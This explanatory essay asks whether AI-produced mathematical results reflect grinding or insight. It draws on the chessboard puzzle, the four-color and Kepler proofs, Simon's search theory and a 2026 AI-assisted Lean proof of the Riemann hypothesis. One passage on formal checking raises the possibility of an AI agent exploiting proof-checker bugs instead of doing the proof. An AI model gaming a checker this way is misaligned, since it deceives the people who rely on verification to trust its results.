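# Telling grinding from insight in AI research results

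## What grinding and insight mean

When an AI system proves a theorem, improves on a record or reports an experiment, the result may come from a new idea or from a long search using an approach specialists already knew. Mathematicians care about the difference because they can reuse a new idea on other problems. Forecasters of AI progress care because a system that searches well may not be able to come up with new ideas.

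On January 29, 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, discussed this difficulty on its podcast, *Epoch After Hours*. Epoch AI researcher Greg Burnham and Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, were talking about a planned benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) made up of unsolved problems. In the published transcript, Burnham describes an awkward case in which an AI system solves a problem that nobody expected to have a boring solution, but mathematicians read the proof and find no new ideas. "It's a grind," he says. The proof settles the problem but seems to be of little use for forecasting what AI will do next.

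Litt counts grinding as a skill, so he thought such a proof does demonstrate something, except when the problem is attention-bottlenecked, meaning that it is open mainly because few people have seriously tried it. But he agreed that mathematicians need a principled way to decide, after the fact, whether a solution contains a really new idea, and he suggested waiting five years to see what others prove with it. The age of a problem is a poor guide. Litt and Aaron Landesman had recently solved a problem that had been open for 40 years, but they did not publish the solution in the *Annals*, the top journal in their field, because in hindsight it was not that interesting.

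At the time, Litt rated the open problems that AI had solved as about as hard as the middling or easier problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. That estimate was soon out of date. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* reports that it became clear around the middle of May 2026 that AI could solve some of the hardest problems in existence. Burnham's question applies to those results too.

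Some vocabulary is necessary before going further. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as true but nobody has proved. A proof derives a statement step by step from things already accepted, and a counterexample is a single case that makes a general statement false. Leonhard Euler, for instance, conjectured that for powers above the second it takes at least *k* positive *k*th powers to add up to another *k*th power. In the 1960s a computer search turned up this:

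27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

In the equation, four fifth powers sum to another fifth power. Euler conjectured that at least five were needed, so the equation disproves his conjecture. It is also a construction, an explicit object that proves something exists. A bound is a proved upper or lower limit on a quantity whose exact value is unknown.

A formal proof is written in a language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that this checking lets people break a problem into small pieces, solve them bit by bit and put them back together, confident that each piece is correct. Many of the AI systems that now produce proofs are language-model agents. In such an agent, a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text) works through a task in many steps, using tools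 such as a code runner, a literature search or a proof checker.

Grinding means reaching a result by long calculation, casework or trial along a path already known to be available. Litt gives a very pure example, the question of which whole numbers are the sum of three cubes. Number theorists know roughly how hard each instance is, and doubling the computing power solves a few more. Some of his colleagues predict the year a problem of this type will be solved from the growth of computing power alone, with reasonable accuracy.

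An insight is an idea that makes a result easier to reach or to see, and that people can state and use apart from that result. In an old puzzle, grinding and insight both lead to the same fact.

### The chessboard without two corners

In 1946, the philosopher Max Black asked whether 31 dominoes can cover an 8 by 8 chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed. Each domino covers two adjacent squares, so 31 dominoes have the same area as the 62 remaining squares, but they cannot cover the board.

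One way to prove it is to try every possible arrangement, which is short enough to show on a smaller board. Consider a 4 by 4 board with columns a to d and rows 1 to 4, with a1 and d4 removed. The domino that covers a2 must also cover either a3 or b2. Suppose it covers a3. Then a4 has only one free neighbor, b4, so it must pair with b4. Now c4 has to pair with c3, b3 with b2, b1 with c1, and d1 with d2, which leaves d3 with no free neighbor. Suppose instead that the first domino covers b2. Then b1 has to pair with c1, d1 with d2, and c2 with c3, and d3 again has no free neighbor. Both cases fail, so no covering exists.

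This proof is complete and correct, but the reader learns only one fact about one board. The same method works on the 8 by 8 board, though the cases branch repeatedly. An intact 8 by 8 board has 12,988,816 coverings, which gives some idea of the scale. A computer can easily work through the cases, but anyone who then wants to know about a 10 by 10 board has to start again.

The other way uses the colors of the squares. A chessboard has 32 squares of each color, and diagonally opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 32 of one color and 30 of the other. Every domino, wherever it lies, covers one square of each color. Thirty-one dominoes would therefore cover 31 squares of each color, so they cannot cover the remaining board.

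Both proofs establish the same statement with the same certainty, but the coloring argument also explains why the covering fails, which lets a reader prove results that the casework doesn't cover. Removing any two squares of the same color, not just opposite corners, makes the covering impossible on a board of any even size. The argument also carries over to puzzles without dominoes. A knight lands on a square of the opposite color with every move, and a tour of all 64 squares takes 63 moves, an odd number, so the knight finishes on the opposite color from the one it started on. Diagonally opposite corners have the same color, so no such tour can run from one to the other.

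The coloring also raises a new question, whether a covering always exists when the two missing squares have different colors. Ralph Gomory proved that it does. His proof uses a closed loop that passes through every square once. The colors alternate along the loop, so removing one square of each color leaves stretches of even length, which dominoes laid end to end can fill. But removing more squares, equally many of each color, can leave a region that has no covering, and counting colors can't show that.

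"Every domino covers one square of each color" is the insight here. It is a single sentence, it replaces millions of cases, and it makes sense to someone who has never heard of the missing corners. (Formal proofs of the same fact can be very long or quite short, depending on what the formal language can express.)

### Four questions about one result

People who call an AI result "just a grind" may be talking about how the solver found it, what the proof contains, what readers learn from it, or what it shows about the system that produced it. In the chessboard example, these agree because a solver who tries cases writes down cases, and the reader learns little from them. In research, a result is often a grind in some of these senses but not others.

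A long search can turn up a beautiful idea. Litt says that some of his own papers consist of one beautiful construction, which he found partly by searching and partly by thinking about where to look. Readers can use the construction without repeating the search.

Noam Elkies's work on the fourth-power case of Euler's conjecture is harder to classify. In 1988 he found three fourth powers that add up to another fourth power, using what Litt calls a very clever computer search. The method would have been hopeless without a computer. Litt thinks naive brute force would probably still be hopeless on today's machines, so Elkies also needed a clever way to make the search small enough for a computer of the time. The solution is four numbers, and anyone can check the arithmetic without learning how to find such numbers, so a reader who wants the idea has to study the method.

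A proof can also contain an idea that its readers miss. Litt describes how, in ordinary human work, a mathematician starts with a straightforward idea for a proof, runs into obstacles, finds ways around them, and ends up with a very ugly written argument in which a reader may well miss the original idea. This matters a great deal to Litt because he thinks a theorem's value lies in someone now understanding the subject better. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston to the same effect: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves."

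The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is an extreme case. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20, 2026 that he had proved it, working with the company's model Claude. The announcement was four pages long, and the formal proof he published the same day was 17 million lines of Lean. The computer check settles whether the theorem is true, but not what a mathematician can learn from the proof. Nobody can tell from the length alone whether it contains a compact idea, a difficulty familiar since the computer proof of the four-color theorem. Readers may come to understand the proof later. On November 5, two weeks before the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, ran the headline "Mathematicians race to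 simplify AI proofs".

The question about the system is the easiest to get wrong, because people tend to read an AI's proof as they would a colleague's. Litt points out that someone working on a hard problem with limited knowledge will at some point need an intermediate fact, and that it takes a lot of reasoning to guess that such a fact might exist and then prove it or find it. A model that has memorized the literature already has the fact, so a solution that would be evidence of reasoning in a person is, at least in part, evidence of recall in the model.

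Burnham had some data on this from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, whose problems are rated for the background knowledge, laborious calculation, and creativity they require. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored lower on problems with higher ratings for background or calculation, but its scores did not correlate with the creativity rating, and GPT-5 and other models showed the same pattern. Those models are now old, and creativity ratings from people who already know the answer may be unreliable. The underlying point has held up better than the data. Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, writes that by the late summer of 2026 a single prompt was enough to solve some problems that she had tried and failed to solve. In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), she says a key ingredient is that the models have taken in the entire body of past mathematics, which no human mathematician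 can do.

### Simon's account of discovery as search

All of this assumes that searching and having an idea are different activities. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found artificial intelligence, disagreed. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (1987), he argued that discovery needs no theory of its own, because scientists use the same processes, mostly heuristic search, as chess players choosing a move or physicians making a diagnosis.

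A problem space consists of starting states, operations that turn one state into another, and goal states. Solving the problem means finding a route from a starting state to a goal state. Brute-force search tries candidates one after another with no guidance about which are promising. Guided search, which includes Simon's heuristic search, uses a heuristic (a rule of thumb), a theory or a trained model to choose what to try next.

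BACON, a program that Simon and his colleagues built to find laws in data, needs very little guidance. Its input can be each planet's distance from the sun, *D*, and the time the planet takes to orbit, *P*. One of its rules is to consider the ratio of two quantities that rise together. Another is to consider the product when one quantity rises as the other falls. *D* and *P* rise together, so the program tries *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so it multiplies the two and gets *D*²/*P*. That rises while *D*/*P* falls, so it multiplies those and gets *D*³/*P*², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law. Simon's 1995 paper *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* reports that four of fourteen college students also found the law when given only the unidentified data and asked for a function to fit them.

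Simon held that a flash of insight is ordinary recognition, in which a person with the right training sees something familiar in new material. In an example from his own work, he considered how often the different words in a book occur. About half occur exactly once, about a sixth occur twice and about a twelfth occur three times. Simon noticed that the formula 1/(*i*(*i*+1)) produces these fractions, and that they can be written as ratios of factorials. He vaguely remembered seeing similar ratios in a printed table of integrals, so he searched the table until he found the function he wanted. He got there partly by recognition and partly by looking things up, and he saw nothing in the process that required a special faculty.

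Craig Kaplan and Simon applied this account to the chessboard puzzle in a 1990 study of people trying to solve it. Wolf, Beskin and Dietrich (1995) describe the theory in *Does Meta-space Theory Explain Insight?*. A solver first searches among placements of dominoes. When that seems to lead nowhere, the solver searches a second, higher space of different ways to represent the problem. Heuristics guide this search too, and the important one here is to notice invariants, features that stay the same whatever the solver tries. In the study, people who solved the puzzle quickly had noticed the relevant invariants sooner, and a wider range of them. Usually they saw that a domino covers one black and one white square, while the two missing squares are the same color. After that, they almost always reached the proof.

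If Kaplan and Simon are right, the coloring argument is also found by search. The solver searched among descriptions of the board instead of among placements, and had better guidance. Grinding and insight then differ in degree, with blind trial at one end, a lucky early glance at the colors at the other, and most research in between.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on this theory. Wolf and colleagues object that no observation could count against it. Whatever people do, a theorist can add another representation or heuristic to fit. The framework can even accommodate a theory in which nobody ever changes representation, by treating it as a higher space with a single point. They keep the finding about invariants but discard the framework. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, judges that the search for general problem-solving strategies, which Simon had pursued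 with Allen Newell, failed. Simon himself acknowledged that the most important discoveries often have to wait until someone finds a good representation, such as differential equations, and the theory has least to offer on how people find such representations.

Still, the objections do not restore a sharp line between the two, because Stellan Ohlsson's own theory of insight also includes search. *Search and insight processes in card sorting games* describes it as an extension of Newell and Simon's theory. People get stuck because they group the elements of a problem badly or impose unnecessary constraints, and they get unstuck by changing how they represent the problem.

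The remaining difference between the two solvers is mostly in what they have at the end. Casework settles one board, and the next board needs another search, usually a bigger one. The coloring argument gives a rule that can be applied to the next board by subtracting the number of squares of one color from the number of the other. This difference is real even if both solvers were searching all along, so this report defines insight by what people can do with an idea, not by how the idea felt or where it came from.

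Grinding, on the other hand, depends on which paths people already know, and that changes over time. Blocks measuring 1 by 2 by 4 cannot fill a 6 by 6 by 6 box, although 27 of them have the right volume, and the proof uses a coloring much like the one on the chessboard. Coloring could be a discovery for someone who met the puzzle unprepared in 1946, but today it is one of the first things for a mathematician to try on a packing problem.

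## Proofs that are checked but not understood

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, two mathematicians at the University of Illinois, announced a proof of the four-color theorem. Anyone can hold the chessboard coloring in mind, but nobody could read this proof to the end because a computer had done much of the work. It started arguments that mathematicians took up again in November 2026 over the Riemann hypothesis.

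The four color theorem is that four colors are enough for any flat map, if countries that share a stretch of border must have different colors. Francis Guthrie raised the question in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a short, readable proof in 1879, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood pointed out that it was wrong.

### How Appel and Haken proved the four-color theorem

The proof of the four color theorem starts by supposing that the theorem is false. Then some maps need five colors, and the proof considers one with the fewest countries, called a minimal counterexample. Four colors are enough for every smaller map. Appel and Haken represented maps as networks, with a dot for each country and a line between two dots when their countries share a border. Adding lines until every region is a triangle can only make the coloring harder, so the proof can assume that every region is a triangle.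 The number of lines that meet at a dot is its degree.

Part of Kempe's argument remained valid after Heawood's criticism. Suppose the minimal counterexample has a dot of degree four. Remove the dot, and four colors are enough for what remains. Then put it back, uncolored. If its neighbors use only three colors, the fourth is free. Otherwise the neighbors are red, blue, green and yellow, in that order around the dot. Start at the red neighbor and follow every path on which red and green alternate. If none of these paths reaches the green neighbor, swap red and green along all of them. The red neighbor turns green, and red becomes free for the uncolored dot. If a path does reach the green neighbor, it forms a closed loop with the uncolored dot, and the loop separates the blue neighbor from the yellow one. No path of blue and yellow dots can cross the loop, so swapping blue and yellow along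 the paths from the blue neighbor frees blue.

Either way, four colors are enough, so a minimal counterexample has no dot of degree four. Smaller degrees are easier. For degree five, Kempe made two swaps at once, but Heawood showed that the swaps can interfere with each other.

A reducible configuration is a piece of network that a minimal counterexample cannot contain. An unavoidable set is a list of pieces where every minimal counterexample must contain at least one. Appel and Haken needed an unavoidable set made up entirely of reducible configurations. A minimal counterexample would then have to contain a piece that it cannot contain, so no minimal counterexample exists and the four color theorem is true.

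They found their list by discharging, a method that Heinrich Heesch had developed. They gave each dot a charge of 6 minus its degree. Euler's formula for a network of *V* dots, *E* lines and *F* regions is *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, which gives *E* = 3*V* − 6 when every region is a triangle. Each line adds one to the degrees of two dots, so the degrees add up to 6*V* − 12 and the charges add up to exactly 12, however large the network is. Dots of degree five have a charge of +1, dots of degree six have 0, and all the others are negative. The mathematicians then moved charge between neighbors according to fixed rules. The total stayed 12, so some dot must end up positive, and the rules limit what its surroundings can look like.

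One rule is enough to prove that every minimal counterexample contains a dot of degree five next to a dot of degree five or six, a fact that Paul Wernicke published in 1904. Let every dot of degree five send a fifth of its charge to each neighbor, and suppose that none of these neighbors has degree five or six. Then every dot of degree five ends at 0, and all of its charge goes to dots of degree seven or more. A dot of degree seven starts at −1. Successive neighbors around it are also neighbors of each other, so at most three of the seven can have degree five. It therefore receives at most 3/5 and ends at −2/5 or lower, and dots of higher degree end lower still. No dot ends with a positive charge, which contradicts the total of 12.

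Those two pairs are an unavoidable set, but nobody knows how to reduce either pair, so the real proof needs larger configurations and many more rules. Appel and Haken used more than 300 rules. When they couldn't reduce a configuration, they changed the rules so that the set no longer needed it. The set they announced had about 1,900 configurations, and they later cut it to 1,476.

The computer mainly tested reducibility. A ring of dots surrounds each configuration, and any coloring of the rest of the network colors the ring. The program lists every coloring of the ring and marks those that can be extended to the configuration inside. Then it marks any coloring that Kempe's swaps would turn into a marked one, and repeats this step until nothing changes. If every coloring is marked, the configuration is reducible. Otherwise the program can try replacing the configuration with a smaller piece.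 The largest rings had 14 dots and 199,291 colorings, counting colorings that differ only in the names of the colors as one. The tests took about 1,200 hours of computer time.

### Errors, length and explanation

People objected to this proof for three reasons that are easy to confuse: it might contain errors, nobody could read and check all of it, and it did not explain why four colors are enough.

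The worry about errors was reasonable, and it applied to the human half of the proof as well as to the program. Appel and Haken had checked the discharging by hand, over hundreds of pages. In 1981 Ulrich Schmidt, who had gone through about 40 percent of that part for a master's thesis, found a mistake, which Appel and Haken repaired. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas later tried to read the whole proof, gave up, and made their own. Their proof, published in 1997, follows the same plan with 633 configurations and 32 rules, and a computer can check both halves. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof based on theirs in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean. After that, people no longer had to trust a program written specially for the four-color problem, only Coq's kernel, the small part that checks each step against the rules of logic.

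The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko developed the second complaint in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He argued that mathematicians had always required proofs to be surveyable, meaning that a person can read through them and hold them in mind, and that accepting Appel and Haken's theorem meant accepting an experiment with a machine as part of mathematics. He imagined Martian mathematicians who come to trust a genius among them so completely that "Simon says" counts as a step in a proof. He thought that trusting a computer is not very different, except that people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

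Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveying is a way of checking a proof, not part of what makes something a proof, so a new way of checking does not change the concept of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, in *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), pointed out that anyone who accepts a long hand calculation already trusts that whoever did it made no mistake. The classification of the finite simple groups supports their view. Its original proof, which does not center on computer work, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred people, and no referee ever read all of it, as Fukui notes in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of how mathematicians come to accept proofs.

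These replies show that people can know a theorem without surveying its proof, but they do much less to answer the complaint about explanation. An explanatory proof also shows why a statement is true, and philosophers have several theories of what this takes. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), Bill Thurston thought the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof arose because people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about whether they were right.

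Thurston was answering *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), in which Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized the way he worked. He had announced a great theorem about three-dimensional spaces and given beautiful hints of its proof, but he hadn't published the whole proof. Jaffe and Quinn argued that this had held the subject back, because other people could neither rely on the theorem nor get credit for finishing the proof. Their criticism is fair, though limited, because an insight that nobody has turned into a proof can be as much of a problem for a field as a proof that nobody understands.

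### What formal checking settled

Thomas Hales ran into the same problems with the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, where the balls fill about 74 percent of space. In 1953 László Fejes Tóth showed how one might reduce the question to a finite calculation, and in 1998 Hales announced that he had carried one out. The proof was about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. After years of work, the referees for the *Annals* reported that they were "99% certain" of the proof but could not check all the computations. The journal published the main paper in 2005 with their caveat, as Fukui relates.

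Hales started Flyspeck in 2003, without waiting for them, to turn the whole proof into a formal one. The project finished in August 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that it took about 20 human work-years and produced about 500,000 lines.

Flyspeck's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture resolved the remaining one percent of doubt, as Gonthier's proof had resolved doubts about the four-color program. This answers the complaint about errors and reduces the need to survey the proof, since a person now has to survey only the statement, the definitions and the proof checker's kernel. But the formal proof explains no more about sphere packing than the informal one did. Some people came to know the proof extremely well through the 20 years of work on it, but when an AI system writes the formal proof, nobody has to learn anything in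 the process.

Defenders of Appel and Haken can reasonably answer the complaint about explanation by pointing out that reducing infinitely many maps to a finite list of cases is itself an insight. "Find an unavoidable set of reducible configurations" is a short instruction that someone can understand without checking a single configuration. The approach also passes the test of being usable apart from the result, since graph theorists have used discharging, the method for proving that the set is unavoidable, on many other coloring problems.

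The reply is right about the plan, but most of the plan was not new in 1976. Kempe had introduced the swaps, and Heesch had contributed discharging and the idea of looking for such a list by computer. Appel and Haken mainly added a way to keep the list manageable. They learned to recognize, from a few visible features, which configurations would probably resist reduction, and adjusted the discharging rules to avoid them before using any computer time. That took ingenuity, but the 1,476 tests that followed were still grinding. A reader who understands everything in the proof except the computer's output knows why a finite check would be enough, but not why every configuration on the list passes.

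### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The zeta function is a formula that encodes the prime numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and also at infinitely many other points in the complex plane. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all those other zeros have real part 1/2, which is now called the Riemann hypothesis. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given number stays as close as possible to its expected value.

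The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge wrote with Claude fills 175,187 files. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The files also prove the same statement for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. No paper accompanied the files, and the short announcement does not contain the proof.

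Alpöge says the idea started from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields. To show that a curve does not have too many points, Stepanov builds an auxiliary polynomial that vanishes several times over at every point of the curve. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counted with multiplicity. If it vanishes *m* times at each of *N* points, then *mN* is at most *D*, so *N* is at most *D*/*m*, and a larger *m* gives a better bound.

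Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, because vanishing several times is defined using derivatives, and nobody knows what it should mean to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had a toy setting in which two different ideas worked together, and he says he steered the work toward a similar situation. A chain of theta lifts replaced multiplicity. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another defined on a different group of symmetries, and each lift in the chain imitates one more unit of multiplicity. Claude proposed using about √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*. Alpöge singles this out as the line that would astonish other mathematicians, and says that Claude had far outpaced him by the end.

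His timeline runs from October 6 to November 16. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a Quanta piece in which Konstantin Kakaes contrasted this long stretch of expert-guided work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

If Alpöge's account is right, the proof contains an insight in the ordinary sense, one that a specialist can state in a sentence. But Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of the argument. Maier wrote that, two days after the release, nobody could explain the proof from end to end, including its author.

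Alpöge drafted a prose version of the proof with Claude, but it came to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. He recalls that its first theorem began with the observation that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. He admits that he may have made odd and inefficient choices in the argument, and he expected much shorter versions to follow quickly.

The verification took about a day. On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof are correct. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Lean's library of mathematics, endorsed the announcement. Dozens of people had compiled the files. Two independent tools had confirmed that the final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib already defined it. Several proof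 checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. The communities added that they look forward to work that will "help explain the new ideas in this proof".

On November 25 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it has about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one, and that six kernels accepted the compact edition the next day. Fukui, who counts every line including blank ones, finds it roughly 150 times shorter than the original. So more than 99 percent of the original text was unnecessary, which took five days to discover.

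Much of the surplus must have been in how the proof was put together, and apparently not in abandoned attempts. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the original files, shows that every file except the last is imported by at least one other file. The files may still contain unused statements, which imports do not reveal.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the argument, now gives readers at least an outline. It describes one hard estimate and two steps that specialists understand well. The estimate, which uses the chains of theta lifts, puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over primes. An integral transform then converts that limit into a statement about zeros, showing that none has real part greater than 1/2. Finally, a classical symmetry pairs every zero whose real part is less than 1/2 with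 one whose real part is greater, so there are none of those either.

The written accounts stop short of the hard part. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, produced a 265-page working guide with the help of three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. On December 2 Olga Holtz posted a much shorter derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026), but it also leaves an arithmetic bound underived. Still, understanding is spreading. On December 1 hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths (*Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

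### Results that people could read

Readers had far less trouble with other AI-assisted proofs from the same weeks. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published on the day of the Riemann announcement, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted proofs by how "digested" they were and put the Riemann proof last.

The other two concern equations for the flow of fluids, and prove that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that some quantity in it grows without limit. For the Euler equations, which ignore friction, there was already a readable proof. For the Navier-Stokes equations, which include it, the paper still needed proper writing, but Terence Tao could see the strategy, which is to construct an approximate solution numerically and then use rigorous estimates to show that an exact solution lies nearby.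 He recognized this as one of the approaches that experts had expected to work. Recognizing that is most of what it takes to judge whether the proof came from grinding or insight, and he could do it on the first day because there was something to read. But he could say only that the Riemann proof seemed to use the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how often a computer has to read its input, had been proved earlier in November. If a quantum algorithm reads its input *T* times, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2*T*. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that any such polynomial, if its values stay between 0 and 1 and vary by a reasonable amount, has an influential variable, a single bit that makes a noticeable difference to the value on average. An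 ordinary algorithm can then read that bit, substitute its value, and repeat with the polynomial that remains. On most inputs, it will soon be able to predict the quantum algorithm's answer. So for yes-or-no questions about typical inputs, a quantum computer cannot get by with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one.

*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run, using an Anthropic model that is not public. The proof has a Lean certificate, as the Riemann proof does. Human experts have also gone through it and understood it, as Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), so they can say what the main idea is and whether they have seen it before. Hardly anyone can do that yet for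 the Riemann proof, though the two theorems have the same logical status.

On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a linear rule that turns vectors into vectors, and an invariant subspace is a collection of vectors that the operator always maps back into the collection. In a space with finitely many complex dimensions, every operator has an eigenvector, a vector it only multiplies by a number, so the line through that vector is an invariant subspace. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the most familiar kind of infinite-dimensional space, has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Per Enflo and Charles Read had long ago built operators without one on more general spaces, and Enflo's paper took about a hundred pages. Claude's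 paper constructs such an operator on Hilbert space, so the answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that proof checkers accepted a formal version.

Five pages are short enough to survey by any standard. That makes it easy to look for an idea but, as with Elkies's fourth powers, doesn't guarantee that there is one. Specialists will have to determine whether they can use any of the new construction on other operators, and how much it draws on the work of Enflo and Read.

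A readable proof can still be wrong. Torres notes that on November 20 Ravi Vakil of Stanford also posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. A colleague had already spent months on the manuscript, but readers using AI models found problems in about eight hours. Vakil then reported the problems in an update.

### What an evaluator learns from a formal check

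A formal check shows that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what mathematicians take it to mean. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because experts had vetted its definition in Mathlib long before there was a proof. With a less famous problem, the same AI system may write both the statement and the proof, so someone has to read the statement very carefully.

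The checkers can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the proof. He had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. He wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. It was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, which leaves little room to suspect that the proof passed because of a bug.

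Evaluators can more easily go wrong when judging the ideas. Someone looking for an insight will naturally read the paper, but the Lean files don't guarantee the paper's argument, because the formal and written proofs can differ. Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues, whose work Torres summarizes, showed that the formal proof OpenAI released with an earlier Navier-Stokes result, for a fluid under an outside force, does not correspond to the written one. In such a case the theorem is true, but the paper's argument may still have a gap, and an evaluator could praise a central idea that the verified proof never uses.

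The names in the code can also mislead. A manuscript by J. L. Nielsen argued that Alpöge's proof is invalid because some of its geometric conditions are trivially true. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) examines this objection by auditing the files. The objection does not undermine the theorem. Proving a condition that always holds contributes nothing to the later steps, and the kernel accepts those steps only if they follow anyway. But the objection is a useful warning to anyone who searches a formal proof for ideas, because a definition with an impressive name may have no content.

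Length is a misleading sign of grinding, at least when an AI system has written the code. Anthropic reports that Claude needed 13 million lines of Lean to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, nearly as many as for the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and nobody thinks his proof is a grind. Hales reports that pruning cut an AI formalization of the best sphere packing in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. Line counts like these mostly reflect how the model writes Lean and how much of the background was missing from the library.

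A formal proof does help to show which parts of an argument matter most. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, believed he had proved that no 3 by 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee doubted the proof and advised him to formalize it. Lean accepted one reduction after another, but Fukui had to state the last step as a separate claim, and he then saw that his manuscript didn't prove it. The same technique works on a correct proof. The Riemann atlas uses Lean to check its final deductions, with the estimate on prime sums as an explicit assumption. Lean accepted everything after the estimate, so a mathematician looking for the new idea can skip those pages and start with the theta lifts.

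## When a better bound contains a new idea

A proof at least gives readers an argument to examine, but people usually report a better bound as one number replacing another. In November 2013 the best bound on gaps between primes fell from 4,680 to 600, and in August 2026 the best upper bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication fell from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Readers can't tell from these numbers that the first improvement came from a new idea and the second mostly from optimization.

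There are three ways to improve a bound. One is to tune a known method by choosing better parameters or running a longer calculation. Another is to replace the method or an essential part of it. The third is to find a better construction, which may take an idea, a search or both. Work on prime gaps went through tuning and replacement within a year, and mathematicians recorded nearly every step online.

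### Gaps between primes

Primes become rarer as numbers grow, so the average gap between neighboring primes increases without limit. The twin prime conjecture is that a gap of 2 still occurs infinitely often. Until 2013 nobody had proved this for 2 or any other fixed gap. That spring Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of neighboring primes are less than 70 million apart.

Zhang started from a method that Daniel Goldston, János Pintz and Cem Yıldırım introduced in 2005. It uses a list of *k* shifts, such as 0, 2 and 6, which gives *k* numbers for each *n*, in this case *n*, *n* + 2 and *n* + 6. The list must be admissible, meaning that no prime always divides at least one of the numbers. (The list 0, 2, 4 fails because one of the three numbers is always a multiple of 3.) Each *n* is given a weight that favors cases where the *k* numbers have few small factors, and the next step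 is to calculate the weighted average of how many of them are prime. If the average is more than 1, some *n* produces at least two primes no further apart than the first and last shifts. Shorter lists can be narrower, so a smaller *k* gives a better bound.

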